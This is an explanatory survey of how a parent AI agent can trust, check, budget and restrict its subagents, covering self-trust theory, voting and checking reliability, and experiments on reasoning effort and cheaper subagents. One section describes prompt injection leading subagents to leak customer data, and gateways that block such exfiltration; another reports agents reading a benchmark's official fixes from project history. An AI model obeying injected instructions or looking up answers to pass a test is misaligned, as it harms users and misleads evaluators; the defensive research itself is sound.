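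This is a much smaller problem for a parent with subagents than for a line of successors. A parent that uses T₃ can approve any number of subagents that use T₂, because it keeps T₃ for itself. The number of proof systems needed depends only on the depth of delegation, so three layers of subagents need four systems, including the parent's. The agents in the bottom layer can still do their work, but they can't approve agents of their own.

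Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also found systems in which agents can keep approving successors without falling below a fixed strength, but these systems have odd side effects. For example, one proves that ordinary set theory contains a contradiction, which almost no mathematician believes.

### Trust without predicting each action

MIRI argues that a parent can't avoid relying on a smarter successor's reasoning by working out everything the successor would do, because if the parent could do that, the successor wouldn't be any smarter. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff named this observation the Vingean principle, after the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge. It requires the parent to base its trust on general facts about how the successor chooses its actions.

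*Vingean reflection* illustrates this with the chess computer Deep Blue. People could conclude from how it searched through possible moves that it was trying to win and reasoned effectively, without being able to predict its next move. In the formal theory, the parent may prove a statement of the form "for every action b, if the successor takes b, then b is safe", but it shouldn't have to check each action individually.

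A parent can simulate a sufficiently limited subagent before running it, but this roughly doubles the computation. If the subagent would use 20,000 tokens, an exact simulation and the real run together take about as much computation as 40,000. The parent would do better to keep the answer from the simulation. For example, it could run the subagent on a copy of the shop's database, inspect the changes, and apply them to the real one. This avoids the second run, as long as the real database hasn't changed in the meantime.

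A parent may be unable to predict a subagent even if the subagent is weaker. A chess grandmaster can be almost certain of beating a beginner without knowing which mistakes the beginner will make. Even knowing the subagent's whole program may not be enough to predict it. MIRI describes someone who knows exactly which complicated machine is inside a box but can't work out where a ball dropped into it will come out. A parent that knows a subagent's weights and brief is in the same position until it runs the model, so it has to reason in probabilities.

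### Why probabilities avoid the obstacle

*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with observing in 2013 that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning. Consider a system that assigns probabilities to statements and can prove that the probabilities of a statement and its negation add up to 1. It can then prove that it gives 0 = 1 a probability below 50%. It can also prove "if the system gives 0 = 1 a probability of at least 90%, then 0 = 1", because it can prove that the first half is false. If a probabilistic version of Löb's theorem held, the system would have to prove 0 = 1, which it doesn't. The same argument fails in ordinary logic because T can't prove that it never proves 0 = 1.

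Such a system can know its own probabilities to within any margin, however small, but not exactly, because the usual proof of Löb's theorem would then work again. One agent could therefore trust another of the same kind to within a tiny margin. Over a series of handovers, the margins could be 0.5%, 0.25%, 0.125% and so on, which never add up to more than 1%.

Armstrong didn't show how to build an agent that trusts its successors in this way. Demski and colleagues point out that the best-known framework for such self-referential probabilities, by Paul Christiano and others, isn't computationally feasible. According to MIRI's agenda, many of the obstacles also carry over into early probabilistic logics. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) therefore replaces full certification of a successor with approximate trust over a limited period.

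### When an agent has no reason to change another

Demski and colleagues say that one agent trusts another if it wouldn't prefer to modify the other when given the chance. This definition doesn't mention proof. They mainly study whether an agent trusts its own later decisions, but the definition also covers two separate agents, such as a parent and a subagent.

Their agents follow updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai introduced in 2009. An updateless agent takes the action it would have wanted to commit to before it learned what situation it was in. Suppose someone who can predict the agent perfectly tosses a fair coin. On heads, they ask the agent for $10. On tails, they give it $100, but only if it would have paid on heads. Once the coin has landed heads, paying just loses the agent $10. But committing to pay before the toss gains it 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 10 = $45 on average, so the updateless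 agent pays. Since it already does what it would have committed to, it seems to have little reason to modify itself.

Demski and colleagues prove this under certain assumptions for two versions of the theory. An agent that follows version 1.1 chooses its responses to all possible situations at once. The proof needs only a fairness assumption, that a policy's value depends on its outward behaviour, so any policy that includes self-modification has the same value as one that behaves identically without it. Demski and colleagues don't find this very satisfying, because the agent settles everything in a single calculation and has no later decisions left to trust.

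Version 1.0 is more realistic because the agent works out each response only when it needs it, but it can settle on a worse choice. Suppose the agent presses a red or a green button on two occasions and can't remember the first. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and otherwise nothing. If it believes there is an 80% chance that it presses red on the other occasion, red is worth 0.8 × 5 = $4 and green only 0.2 × 10 = $2. So it presses red, though it would gain from modifying itself to press green on both occasions.

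Their second theorem assumes that such cases don't occur. The third, which they consider an improvement, makes five assumptions about how the agent reasons and concludes that the agent never strictly prefers a self-modifying action. This theorem doesn't cover a parent that relies on a subagent with less computation, which is the case in the last column of the table.

| Assumption | What it requires | How a smaller subagent could violate it |
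|---|---|---|
| Limited Self-Modification | Each modification changes one response and triggers no further modifications | Moving the subagent to another model can change all its responses |
| Fine-Grained Fairness | Forcing a response is worth as much as if the agent already responded that way | The same answer costs more or less depending on who works it out |
| Faith in Joint Argmax | The agent expects its later choice to be at least as good as the best one it could specify now | The subagent may stop before it finds the best option |
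| Action Coordination | The best response in one situation stays best when the agent also responds well in another | The subagent may not know what the other subagents are doing |
| Knowledge of Decision Procedure | The agent is certain that it takes the action its decision rule rates highest | The parent may not know what shortcuts the subagent takes |

Fairness is a particular problem for a parent that sets thinking budgets. Demski and colleagues explain it as the idea that the world shouldn't punish an agent for the details of how it thinks, but charging for tokens penalizes an agent for thinking longer. A parent therefore can't use the theorem to choose between a subagent that reaches an answer in 1,000 tokens and one that needs 100,000.

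Demski and colleagues themselves consider Faith in Joint Argmax rather strong, and compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is. Suppose the best repair for the double charges is worth 10. A subagent with a small budget finds it 70% of the time and otherwise returns one worth 5, for an average of 8.5. If the parent already knows a repair worth 9, it would dictate that repair rather than let the subagent choose. It might still let the same subagent choose if the subagent had a larger budget.

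*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* allows the agent to misjudge its later choice by some amount ε. The apparent advantage of self-modification over leaving the agent alone is then at most ε, plus similar errors from the last two assumptions in the table. If the agent faces the same decisions repeatedly and learns from them, the average error tends to zero. The paper's main result still assumes that what the agent does in one situation is independent of what it does in another. The paper drops that assumption either by accepting an agent that may miss the best possible policy or by requiring the agent to explore.

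An average over many rounds is of little use to a parent that creates a subagent for one job. Suppose an agent makes a serious error in rounds 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on. After 10,000 rounds it has made 100 errors, an error rate of 1%, and the rate keeps falling even though the errors never stop.

### Twenty subtasks that must all succeed

A parent that can't prove its subagents are reliable may still be able to bound the probability of a failure. Suppose the shop's new payment library requires changes in 20 parts of the code, each made by a different subagent, and the shop works only if all 20 are correct. If each subagent succeeds 99% of the time and their errors are independent, the probability that all of them succeed is 0.99²⁰, or about 0.82. If each succeeds 95% of the time, the probability is about 0.36.

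The parent could give each subtask to three subagents and accept the majority answer. The majority is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

0.95³ + 3 × 0.95² × 0.05 = 0.993

The probability that all 20 majorities are right is then about 0.86, with three times the compute. With five subagents per subtask, it is about 0.98. Voting helps only when each subagent is right more than half the time. If each is right 40% of the time, a majority of three is right only 35% of the time.

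These figures assume that the subagents' errors are independent, which may not be true if they run on the same model. Each could still fail 5% of the time, but some of those failures could come from a shared misunderstanding that makes all three wrong at once.

| Failures that all three share | Majority right on one subtask | All 20 subtasks right |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.3% | 0.86 |
| 1 percentage point of the 5 | 98.5% | 0.74 |
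| 2 percentage points | 97.7% | 0.63 |
| All 5 | 95.0% | 0.36 |

More votes can't remove the shared failures. If these account for 2 percentage points of each subtask's failure rate, the probability that all 20 subtasks succeed can't rise above 0.98²⁰, or about 0.67, even with a thousand subagents per subtask. Different models or differently worded briefs may help more than extra votes, but only if they lead to different mistakes.

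Errors shared by subtasks have the opposite effect. If the only possible failure is a mistake in the parent's instructions that ruins all 20 subtasks, and it happens 5% of the time, then everything succeeds 95% of the time. The parent can add up the subtasks' failure probabilities to get a bound that holds however the errors are related. With 20 subtasks at 99% reliability, the chance of any failure is at most 20%, so everything succeeds at least 80% of the time. At 95% reliability the sum is 100%, so the bound is useless.

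To guarantee a 95% overall success rate in this way, the parent needs each subtask to fail at most 0.25% of the time. To be 95% confident of that, it would need about 1,200 successful tests in a row, far more than a parent with 20 changes to make can run.

### When checking is cheap enough

A parent that can recognise a wrong answer can work with a less precise estimate of its subagents' reliability. Suppose it checks every result, its checks are always right, and it allows one retry. If each attempt independently succeeds 95% of the time, a subtask fails when both attempts fail, which happens 0.25% of the time. All 20 subtasks succeed with probability 0.95, and the parent runs an average of 1.05 subagents per subtask. This is more reliable than a majority vote of three subagents, and it uses less compute if a check takes less than about 1.9 times the compute of a subagent run.

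The parent also has to compare delegating with checks to doing the work itself. If doing the work itself would cost as much as 10 subagent runs, delegating is cheaper as long as each check costs less than about 8.5 runs. When the parent runs on a strong, expensive model, a check can easily exceed this limit if the parent has to read all the code that the subagent read.

How much work it takes to check a claim depends on the kind of claim. Finding two numbers whose product is 8,051 takes some searching, but anyone can confirm that 83 × 97 = 8,051. Similarly, a bug hunter can return a test that reproduces the double charge, and the parent only has to run it. A list of payment files is harder to check. The parent can open each file and confirm that it handles payments, but it may have to repeat the search to confirm that no file is missing.

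Formal proofs are a particularly favourable case because even a simple program can check them. The parent can accept a proof that passes the check even if the subagent is weak, careless or dishonest. If the subagent never finds a proof, the parent gets no result rather than a false one. The parent still has to make sure that the theorem proved is the one it intended.

If the parent's check misses a fifth of the wrong answers, the probability that all 20 subtasks succeed falls from 0.95 to 0.79. Retries also help less when the subagent tends to repeat its mistake, although the parent then at least knows that the subtask has failed. Checking a random sample takes less work but is much less reliable. Checking five of the 20 results has a 25% chance of finding the error if one result is wrong, and an 81% chance of finding at least one error if five are wrong.

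### Permissions that can only shrink

All these probabilities depend on errors being accidental, so they may not hold under prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that the subagent reads. The attacker can then choose which mistake the subagent makes, and can give the same instructions to every subagent that votes. Checking a subagent's report doesn't help if the subagent has already sent the customer list to the attacker.

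Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, proposes a guarantee that doesn't depend on the subagent's judgment. A gateway outside the model inspects each action before it happens, and blocks any that exceed the subagent's authority. That authority has four parts: the resources the subagent may use (R), the types of action it may take (A), the kinds of data it may handle (D), and the combinations of actions it may not perform (X). When one agent delegates to another, the gateway combines the parent's authority with what the subagent's role allows:

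(R₁ ∩ R₂, A₁ ∩ A₂, D₁ ∩ D₂, X₁ ∪ X₂)

The subagent keeps only the permissions in both and all the prohibitions in either, so it can't gain a permission its parent lacks, whatever the parent writes in the brief. Muruaga traces this kind of narrowing to earlier work on capability-based computer security.

The subagent also inherits limits on six quantities, including the depth of delegation, the number of irreversible effects and the amount of computation. No agent's limit can be higher than its parent's. So if a parent has a compute limit of 100,000 tokens and gives a subagent 20,000, that subagent can't give 50,000 to an agent of its own.

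Another limit is on possible damage, which Muruaga calls the blast radius. Each resource has a damage rating between 0 and 1. Suppose the test database is rated 0.1, the code 0.4 and the live customer database 0.7. The parent has a limit of 0.8 and has already used 0.3, so it has 0.5 left and can reach the code and the test database. It creates a subagent with a limit of 0.6. The subagent inherits the 0.3 already used, so it has 0.3 left and can reach only the test database.

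Muruaga proves that a subagent can never reach a resource that was out of its parent's reach, because under the rules the set of permitted resources can't grow, the limit can't rise, and the amount already used can't fall. The theorem compares each subagent only with the agents above it, so it doesn't bound what ten subagents of the same parent could do together. To bound that, the gateway would have to charge all ten to a single account.

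The prohibited combinations are pairs of actions that are harmless separately. For example, a subagent may need to read confidential orders or send email outside the company, but doing both would let it leak the orders. The gateway records the subagent's actions and, after one action in a pair, blocks the other. Muruaga proves that no sequence of permitted actions can lead to a prohibited outcome if every such outcome requires at least one pair on the list and the gateway checks actions one at a time.

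The list therefore has to be complete. On InjecAgent, a set of simulated attacks on agents that use tools, the full list blocked all 544 attempts to steal data. When Muruaga removed a single pair, 39.9% of the attempts succeeded.

Muruaga also tested the gateway on AgentDojo, which simulates office, banking, travel and messaging tasks. The test inserted the attacker's action directly after the agent's first legitimate one, so the outcome didn't depend on whether the model would have resisted the attack. The gateway reduced the success rate of attempts to send data or money out from between 75% and 100%, depending on the type of task, to zero. The success rate fell from 38.6% to 4.0% for destructive attacks, and from 90.5% to 12.1% for attacks that altered records or made bookings. The last two reductions came mostly from a separate check that each action fits the task the user declared at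 the start.

The gateway also blocked some legitimate work. The agent's task completion rate fell by 13.9 percentage points across 949 combinations of a task and an attack, or by 8.6 points when a simulated human could approve risky actions. Another gateway, Progent, also blocked every attack in a direct comparison and left the agent about as useful. All the tests were simulations, and Muruaga designed the attacks that specifically targeted the new system.

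### What shrinking permissions leave open

A gateway of this kind doesn't check whether a permitted action is a good idea. A subagent that may issue refunds can refund the wrong customer, because the gateway checks the type of action but not every detail. On InjecAgent, 60.4% of the attacks meant to do direct harm still succeeded, each through a single action the agent was permitted to take. An attacker can also split a prohibited combination of actions across two sessions, because the gateway starts each session with an empty record.

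Permissions can't ensure that a subagent does its job either. A subagent with no permissions is safe by this standard but useless. A compute limit guarantees that the subagent won't use more than a set amount, but not that this amount is enough to find the bug.

A subagent has narrower permissions than its parent, but the parent can act on the subagent's report with its own wider permissions. Suppose a bug hunter with read-only access wrongly concludes that the shop's fraud check causes the double charges. The bug hunter can't remove the check, but its parent can, and the gateway may well allow this because the parent has permission to edit the code. Muruaga's system never treats a subagent's message as authorization, so a report can't give the parent new permissions, but it can still mislead the parent into misusing the ones it has. The harm a bad report can do therefore depends on the parent's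 permissions, and a parent that can't check its subagents' reports should have narrow permissions too.

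## Experiments on matching reasoning to difficulty

A parent rarely has its subagents' performance profiles, so it has to use the task description, and perhaps past runs, to estimate how much extra thinking would help. Since 2025, several research groups have built controllers that set budgets from such estimates and have compared them with simpler rules, such as giving every task the same budget.

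### What higher effort buys

*What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) calls reasoning effort a credence good, an economist's term for something whose worth the buyer can't judge even after using it. Car repairs are an example, because the driver can tell that the car runs but not whether it needed the new part. Similarly, a parent agent can see that a high-effort subagent fixed the bug, but not whether a low-effort one would have fixed it too. Honest billing doesn't help, because it doesn't show what would have happened at another setting.

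In one experiment, eight models attempted the same tasks at different effort levels. The tasks were 30 competition mathematics problems, 198 graduate-level science questions, 89 command-line tasks and 44 changes to real codebases. Higher effort often helped a lot. GPT-5.6 Luna solved 49% of the command-line tasks at low effort and 71% at the highest level tested. But Kimi K3 solved 78% at low effort, 81% at high and 73% at maximum. *How Do AI Agents Waste Your Money?* (2026) also tested Kimi K3 at four effort levels on four benchmarks, and found that more reasoning didn't always raise its success rate.

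Higher effort also cost much more on tasks that didn't need it. On the code changes that GPT-5.6 Sol completed at every level, the average cost rose from $0.27 at low effort to $1.24 at the highest. At the highest level, the model made 28 calls per task instead of 15, and each call had to process a longer history. Turning reasoning off didn't reliably save money. On tasks that GPT-5.6 Luna solved at every level, it averaged 21.5 calls without reasoning and 5.4 at low effort, and it cost 4.6 times as much without reasoning.

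Some of the apparent benefit of higher reasoning effort came from looking up answers. The code benchmark's files include each project's history, which can contain the official fix. GPT-5.6 Sol read that fix on 16% of tasks at low effort and 75% at the highest effort, while its success rate rose from 61% to 77%. When Sun and colleagues removed the history and restricted internet access, the success rate was 59% at both levels. With only 44 tasks, some difference could have gone undetected, but in this experiment effort changed the agent's strategy at least as much as the quality of its reasoning.

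Agents sometimes failed at higher effort on tasks they had solved at lower effort. At its highest setting, GPT-5.6 Sol solved five command-line tasks it had failed at the second-highest, but failed eight it had solved there. Much of this could be luck. If an agent has an 80% chance of solving a task at either level, it will succeed at the lower level and fail at the higher one 0.8 × 0.2 = 16% of the time. In data with four runs per task, Sun and colleagues found that such reversals happened about as often as expected by chance.

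*The Price of Thinking* (2026) illustrates how hard it is to measure small differences in accuracy. It compared Claude Sonnet 5 with effort explicitly set to high and with no effort setting, which according to the documentation also means high. Accuracy differed by 1.3 percentage points, and the experiment couldn't rule out a difference of 4.7 points.

### Predicting difficulty from the question

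The simplest way to set a model's reasoning effort is to let the model choose it. Sun and colleagues asked models to read each task description and choose the lowest effort at which they expected to succeed. When the computation used to make the choice was included, this method had no consistent advantage over choosing effort levels at random.

Trained predictors do better. In *Learning How Hard to Think*, Damani, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025) trained a predictor to estimate how much each extra attempt at a question would help. If a single attempt succeeds with probability λ, the kth attempt adds λ(1 − λ)^(k−1) to the chance that at least one succeeds. Their method gives each attempt to the question where it adds the most, which applies the equal-gains rule to whole attempts.

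The predictor correctly classified questions as harder or easier than the median 84% of the time for mathematics and 74% for code, compared with 50% for guessing. It was right 72% of the time, against the same 50% baseline, when predicting which chat messages would benefit from a stronger model or a search that uses more compute.

On mathematics problems, at an average of at least eight attempts per problem, a 7-billion-parameter model using the controller matched the success rate of equal allocation with 25 to 50% fewer attempts. On ordinary chat messages, the controller saved at most 10%.

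On code, the controller did worse than equal allocation at high budgets because the model had no chance of solving half of the problems. If the predictor gives one of these problems a 1% chance, a first attempt appears to add 1 percentage point, more than the 0.8 points from a seventh attempt at a problem with a 50% chance. Each of the next 20 attempts at the impossible problem also appears to add more than that seventh attempt. A version that sorted problems into broad difficulty bands, with one budget per band, always did better than equal allocation. A parent would probably also do better with a few broad categories than with precise estimates.

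Running the predictor adds almost no computation, but the reported savings leave out its training, which takes many attempts at each of more than 3,000 questions. The mathematics results also assume a perfect way to recognise a correct answer.

Zhai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Test-Time Compute Allocation for Reasoning LLMs via Constrained Policy Optimization*, predicted budgets from 16 simple features, such as a question's length and how many numbers it contains. They collected 48 answers to each of 200 competition mathematics questions, calculated the best allocation, and trained a classifier to imitate it. They used the majority answer to each question as the final one. With an average of about three attempts per question, DeepSeek-V3 scored 53.4% with random budgets, 57.5% with the classifier and 58.6% with the calculated allocation.

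The classifier agreed with the calculated allocation more than 91% of the time, but if the average budget is 1.5 attempts, a classifier that always predicted one attempt would be right about 83% of the time. A second attempt doesn't help a majority vote, because two different answers tie, so a useful increase means at least four attempts. To keep the average at 1.5, about five questions in six must therefore get a single attempt.

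The paper's largest reported gain, 12.8%, also comes from a weak comparison. The fixed budget in that comparison was two attempts, which scored no better than one, while the adaptive method averaged 2.6 attempts. Finally, the scores varied by only about 0.1 points between training runs. That is surprisingly little if each run was scored on its own 40 held-out questions, so the results may include questions from the training set.

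### Dividing a budget within one task

A parent that splits a task must decide which parts get more thought. In *Plan and Budget*, Lin, Zeng and colleagues (2026) had a small model divide each query into sub-questions and score their difficulty. In their theory, the uncertainty left after b tokens is c/b^β, where c is the initial uncertainty and a higher β means uncertainty falls faster. They derive a formula for the best split, although it satisfies the equal-gains rule only if β is the same for every sub-question. Their experiments don't test this formula, because c and β are unknown in practice and the experiments instead use the difficulty scores and schedules that give earlier sub-questions more tokens.

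Their largest gain in accuracy, a relative increase of about 70%, was on a travel-planning benchmark. A 32-billion-parameter model with one overall token limit and no plan satisfied the constraints 13.8% of the time, and their method raised this to 23.3%. But the same model reached 22.6% with a plan and one overall limit, so nearly all of the gain came from the plan.

Compared with an equal split between sub-questions, weighting the split by difficulty changed accuracy on mathematics by −1.2 to +0.4 points across four models, and token use by −1% to +3%. On travel planning, one of the schedules that favour early steps used 6 to 12% fewer tokens than the equal split. The success rate changed by −1.0 to +2.4 points, about as much as it varied between runs. These token counts include the planning.

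*ZEBRA* (Hamri and Talgam-Cohen, 2026) tested the equal-gains rule directly. Its system writes a program in four phases: planning, decomposition, implementation and refinement. A controller model estimates the highest quality each phase can reach, a, and how many tokens the phase needs to reach 50% and 90% of that. The system then fits the curve a(1 − e^(−bx)) to each phase, where x is the phase's token budget and b is how fast its quality improves, and calculates the split of tokens between phases that equalises their marginal gains. A second version multiplies the phases' qualities instead of adding them, because a failure in one phase can ruin the whole program.

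The experiments used GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on 150 programming problems, with a budget of half what the system uses without a limit. The two versions kept 92% and 94% of the unlimited system's score, compared with 88% when the controller model chose the split itself. Compared with the multiplying version, equal shares scored 5 to 6 points lower, and the controller model scored about 4 points lower when it chose the split after seeing ZEBRA's curves. This suggests that the controller model was better at estimating the curves than at using them to split the budget.

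The estimates didn't have to be accurate. Random errors that could halve or double the curves' parameters lowered the score by only 1.4 points, which wasn't statistically significant. Assigning the curves to the wrong phases lowered it by 2.6 points. The shop's file search and bug hunt showed the same pattern.

ZEBRA's curves assume that a larger budget never makes the result worse. Hamri and Talgam-Cohen ensured this by using tests to score the best program from each run, which a deployed system often can't do. When they scored the last valid program instead, ZEBRA still did better than the model's own split of the budget.

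A much simpler rule gives each phase the share of the budget that it usually uses when the system runs without a limit. This rule matched the adding version and came within about 1 point of the multiplying version. On a three-phase question-answering task, splitting the budget equally among the phases matched ZEBRA.

These comparisons leave out the cost of ZEBRA's controller, which takes about a third of a budget set at half of unlimited spending. When the controller's cost came out of the budget, ZEBRA still beat the model's own split by 1.4 points on programming at 80% of unlimited spending, but its advantage on question answering at 50% was no longer significant. The programming tasks cost only a cent or two each, so the controller would take a smaller share of the budget on a larger job. Even so, a developer with records of past runs could get most of the benefit without a controller.

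### Deciding turn by turn

A controller can also set the budget as the work proceeds. *PORA* traces this approach to Russell and Wefald's work on metareasoning, and to a 2024 method by De Sabbata and colleagues that used the value of computation as a training reward to teach language models to reason selectively. By 2026, researchers were training controllers for tasks with many steps, where tokens used on early steps are unavailable for later ones.

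Jali, Nayak and Joshi (2026) used three models in *Not All Turns Are Equally Hard*. One splits a mathematics problem into sub-questions, a small budgeter allows between 256 and 4,096 tokens for each, and a solver answers them in turn. Training rewarded the budgeter for a correct final answer and penalised it for exceeding a total token limit for the whole problem. The table gives averages over five mathematics benchmarks, and the token counts include all three models.

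| How the budget was set | Accuracy | Tokens per problem |
|---|---|---|
| 512 tokens per turn | 52.3% | 2,705 |
| Trained budgeter, total of 3,000 | 53.6% | 2,586 |
| 1,024 tokens per turn | 54.6% | 4,095 |
| Trained budgeter, total of 5,000 | 58.5% | 3,556 |
| 2,048 tokens per turn | 59.4% | 6,087 |
| Untrained budgeter | 59.1% | 5,803 |
| Trained budgeter, total of 8,000 | 62.7% | 5,606 |
| 4,096 tokens per turn | 65.3% | 11,317 |
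| Trained budgeter, total of 10,000 | 65.8% | 7,798 |

The untrained budgeter did about as well as a fixed limit of 2,048 tokens per turn. The trained budgeter matched the best fixed limit with 31% fewer tokens, but was only slightly better than a fixed limit when the total budget was small. Showing the trained budgeter all the sub-questions in advance saved a further 13% at the largest total budget, with almost the same accuracy. A parent that plans the whole job before creating its subagents also knows the sub-questions in advance. However, the solver was specially trained to follow length limits, and the savings were smaller outside mathematics.

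*PORA* saves the state of a task partway through, continues it once with a short reasoning allowance and once with a long one (128 and 1,024 tokens in most settings), and records the final result and total processing of each run. It then trains a controller with fewer than 5,000 parameters to predict the difference between the two runs.

On questions about earlier conversations, PORA scored up to 33 points above the best existing method. In the test with the 33-point gain, the same agent with a short thinking allowance at every step was 30 points ahead of that method, so the controller added only about 3 points. A fairer comparison is with the same agent given a long thinking allowance at every step.

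| Task (Gemma 4 31B) | Always short | Always long | PORA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory, key–value | 74.2% | 73.5% | 77.4% |
| Memory, vector | 71.0% | 74.8% | 81.3% |
| Memory, summaries | 79.4% | 83.9% | 81.3% |
| Programming | 68.3% | 73.0% | 73.8% |
| Mathematics | 91.8% | 95.0% | 95.4% |

PORA's largest gain over the long allowance, 6.5 points, wasn't statistically significant, partly because the 155 questions come from only five sets of conversations. The savings are more convincing. On programming, PORA used half as many tokens as the long allowance, not counting the tokens its controller read. On mathematics, it made 31% fewer requests. With the smaller Phi-4 model, it did slightly worse on memory questions than either fixed allowance.

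### Starting with low effort

A parent that can check results may not need to predict difficulty. Sun and colleagues tested a rule they call naïve laddering, which starts at the lowest effort and retries once at the highest if an external check fails. Compared with always using the highest effort, the median saving was 25% on mathematics, 42% on science questions and 16% on code changes. On the command-line tasks, laddering lowered the cost for four models and raised it for the other four.

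Laddering never had a lower success rate than the highest effort alone, but the calculation guaranteed this. It combined existing runs and counted a task as solved if either the low-effort or the high-effort run had solved it, which assumes a perfect check of the low-effort result. A second attempt also raises the success rate by itself. On a separate set of 113 software tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 60% with up to two low-effort attempts, at an average cost of $1.69 per task. A low-effort attempt followed by a high-effort one solved 77% for $3.80, and two high-effort attempts solved 80% for $6.04.

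Suppose a low-effort attempt uses c_L compute and succeeds with probability p, while a high-effort attempt uses c_H. Laddering uses c_L + (1 − p)c_H on average, which is less than c_H when p is greater than c_L/c_H. If high effort uses 2.5 times as much compute, laddering saves compute only when low effort succeeds more than 40% of the time. In the shop, laddering would suit the bug hunt if the parent already had a test for the double charge, but not the file list, which is hard to check.

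### Adaptive against uniform budgets

The benefit of an adaptive budget depends heavily on what it is compared with. A fair baseline is a simple budget that the developer has chosen using similar tasks.

| Study | Simple alternative | Adaptive budget's result | Controller's cost | Equal-gains rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damani and colleagues, mathematics | Equal attempts | Same success, 25–50% fewer attempts | Negligible to run, training left out | Tested |
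| Zhai and colleagues, DeepSeek-V3 | Random budgets | 4 points higher | Under 1% to run, training left out | Tested |
| Lin and colleagues | Equal split | No consistent gain in accuracy | Counted | Assumed, then replaced |
| Hamri and Talgam-Cohen | Usual share of spending | At most about 1 point higher | Left out | Tested |
| Jali and colleagues | Best fixed limit per turn | Same accuracy, 31% fewer tokens | Counted, training left out | Not used |
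| *PORA*, programming | Always long | Same success, half the tokens | Left out | Not used |

The clearest savings came from controllers trained on tasks similar to the ones they would face. A parent with an unfamiliar job has no such training data, and setting budgets by its own judgement of difficulty may work no better than using a fixed budget. This is another reason to start from settings its developer has tested, unless the parent has a record of which kinds of task need more thought or an easy way to check the result. This advice is partly extrapolation, because most of the tests used short problems, and none had a parent set budgets for subagents that worked independently for hours.

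## Experiments on cheaper and more numerous subagents

Besides adjusting how long a subagent thinks, a parent can give the work to a cheaper model, or split it among several subagents instead of thinking longer itself. Experiments on both options are easy to misread. Five agents may beat one only because they used five times as many tokens, and delegation may look cheap only because the study left out the subagents' cost. Few studies so far have held total computation equal.

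### Handing routine work to a small model

In *Delegent*, Gu and Lin (2026) tested a coding agent much like the shop's. The parent was GPT-6.1 Sol, a frontier model (one of the most capable available). Its subagents ran on either Qwen3.8, which has 27 billion parameters, or MiniCPM5, which has 2 billion and fits on a laptop. The subagents searched the code, reproduced bugs and ran tests. The parent read their reports and did the main coding itself.

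On 50 long programming tasks from the DeepSWE benchmark, the parent solved 29 without the small models, at an average cost of $2.11. With the 27-billion-parameter subagents, it also solved 29, and its own cost fell by 67% to $0.70. With the 2-billion-parameter subagents, it solved 30, and its own cost fell by 66%. On 694 search questions, the parent answered 663 correctly with or without the 27-billion-parameter subagents, and using them cut its own cost by 59%.

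These savings exclude the cost of the subagents, which ran on the researchers' own hardware. At a commercial provider's prices, the 27-billion-parameter model would add 10 cents to the cost of a DeepSWE task, and the total cost would still fall by 62%. On a set of shorter programming tasks, it would fall by 43%.

Gu and Lin didn't price the subagents' work on search, where the total cost could be quite different. The parent made about 4 calls per question instead of 8, but its subagents made 194. In the coding tests, each subagent call would have cost about a tenth of a cent. At that rate, the 194 calls would add 19 cents to a question that the parent could answer alone for 9 cents. Search calls are probably cheaper, because the small model didn't reason before answering, but delegation saves money only if each call costs less than about 0.03 cents. So the coding result is good evidence that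 delegation lowers the total bill, but the search result mainly shows that a parent can move work onto hardware its owner already has.

The small models didn't noticeably reduce quality. Across three sets of coding tasks, the parent solved 138 of 175 tasks without the small models, 138 with the larger of the two and 139 with the smaller. A loss of a few percentage points could still go undetected in a sample of this size.

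The parent saves more when it would otherwise do more routine work. On tasks that took it more than 200 calls without the small models, its cost fell to about a quarter. On tasks that took fewer than 25, it fell only to about 60%, and one task in nine became more expensive. Claude Opus 5.5, which plans more before it acts, saved only 31% as the parent on DeepSWE. Delegation was also slower. With the larger of the small models, the median DeepSWE task took 38 minutes instead of 25.

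### Keeping the main work with the parent

Gu and Lin also gave the parent a short instruction to delegate investigation and testing, make the code changes itself, ask for reports of at most 150 words, and check any fact that a repair depended on. The table shows the effect on the 50 DeepSWE tasks. The costs are those of Sol, including any subagents that ran on it.

| Subagents' model | Instruction | Tasks solved | Cost of Sol |
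|---|---|---|---|
| Sol | No | 29 | 100% |
| Sol | Yes | 34 | 60% |
| 27 billion parameters | No | 28 | 55% |
| 27 billion parameters | Yes | 29 | 33% |
| 2 billion parameters | No | 22 | 51% |
| 2 billion parameters | Yes | 30 | 34% |

The 67% saving is measured against the first row, where Sol started subagents on 98% of these tasks even without the instruction. Those subagents accounted for 53% of its cost. Of the 67 percentage points saved, 40 came from the instruction and 27 from moving the subagents to a cheaper model.

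The instruction seems to matter most for the weakest subagents. When the subagents used the 2-billion-parameter model, the parent solved 22 of 50 tasks without the instruction and 30 with it. With so few tasks, chance could explain some of that gap. The instruction also made several changes at once, including a ban on keeping a task list, so the experiment can't show how much of the gain came from leaving the code changes to the parent.

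A separate experiment supports that explanation. *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (Samway, D'souza and colleagues, 2026) had agents rebuild 200 programs, each from a working copy and its documentation, without the source code. The parent ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and its subagents on Luna, a much cheaper model from the same family. When the subagents only explored the program and planned, the team achieved 47.5% of the improvement that an all-Sol team made over a single agent, for 13.9% of the added cost. When the subagents wrote the code, the team did worse than Sol alone and cost more.

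A weak model can therefore be a useful subagent even if it couldn't do the whole job. In Gu and Lin's tests, the 2-billion-parameter model solved none of 30 DeepSWE tasks by itself. Its mistakes in a report that the parent can check do limited harm, but a mistake in the code can affect everything built on it. Dividing work by type also means the parent doesn't have to predict each task's difficulty, which untrained models do poorly.

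Results conflict on whether the parent or the subagents should get the stronger model. Samway and colleagues found that with Luna subagents, upgrading the parent from Terra, the middle model in the family, to Sol raised the score by 15.4%. A Terra parent with Luna subagents scored 10.3% below Sol alone. But *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) reports that web-search teams with strong subagents and a weak coordinator did better than the reverse in all three model families tested.

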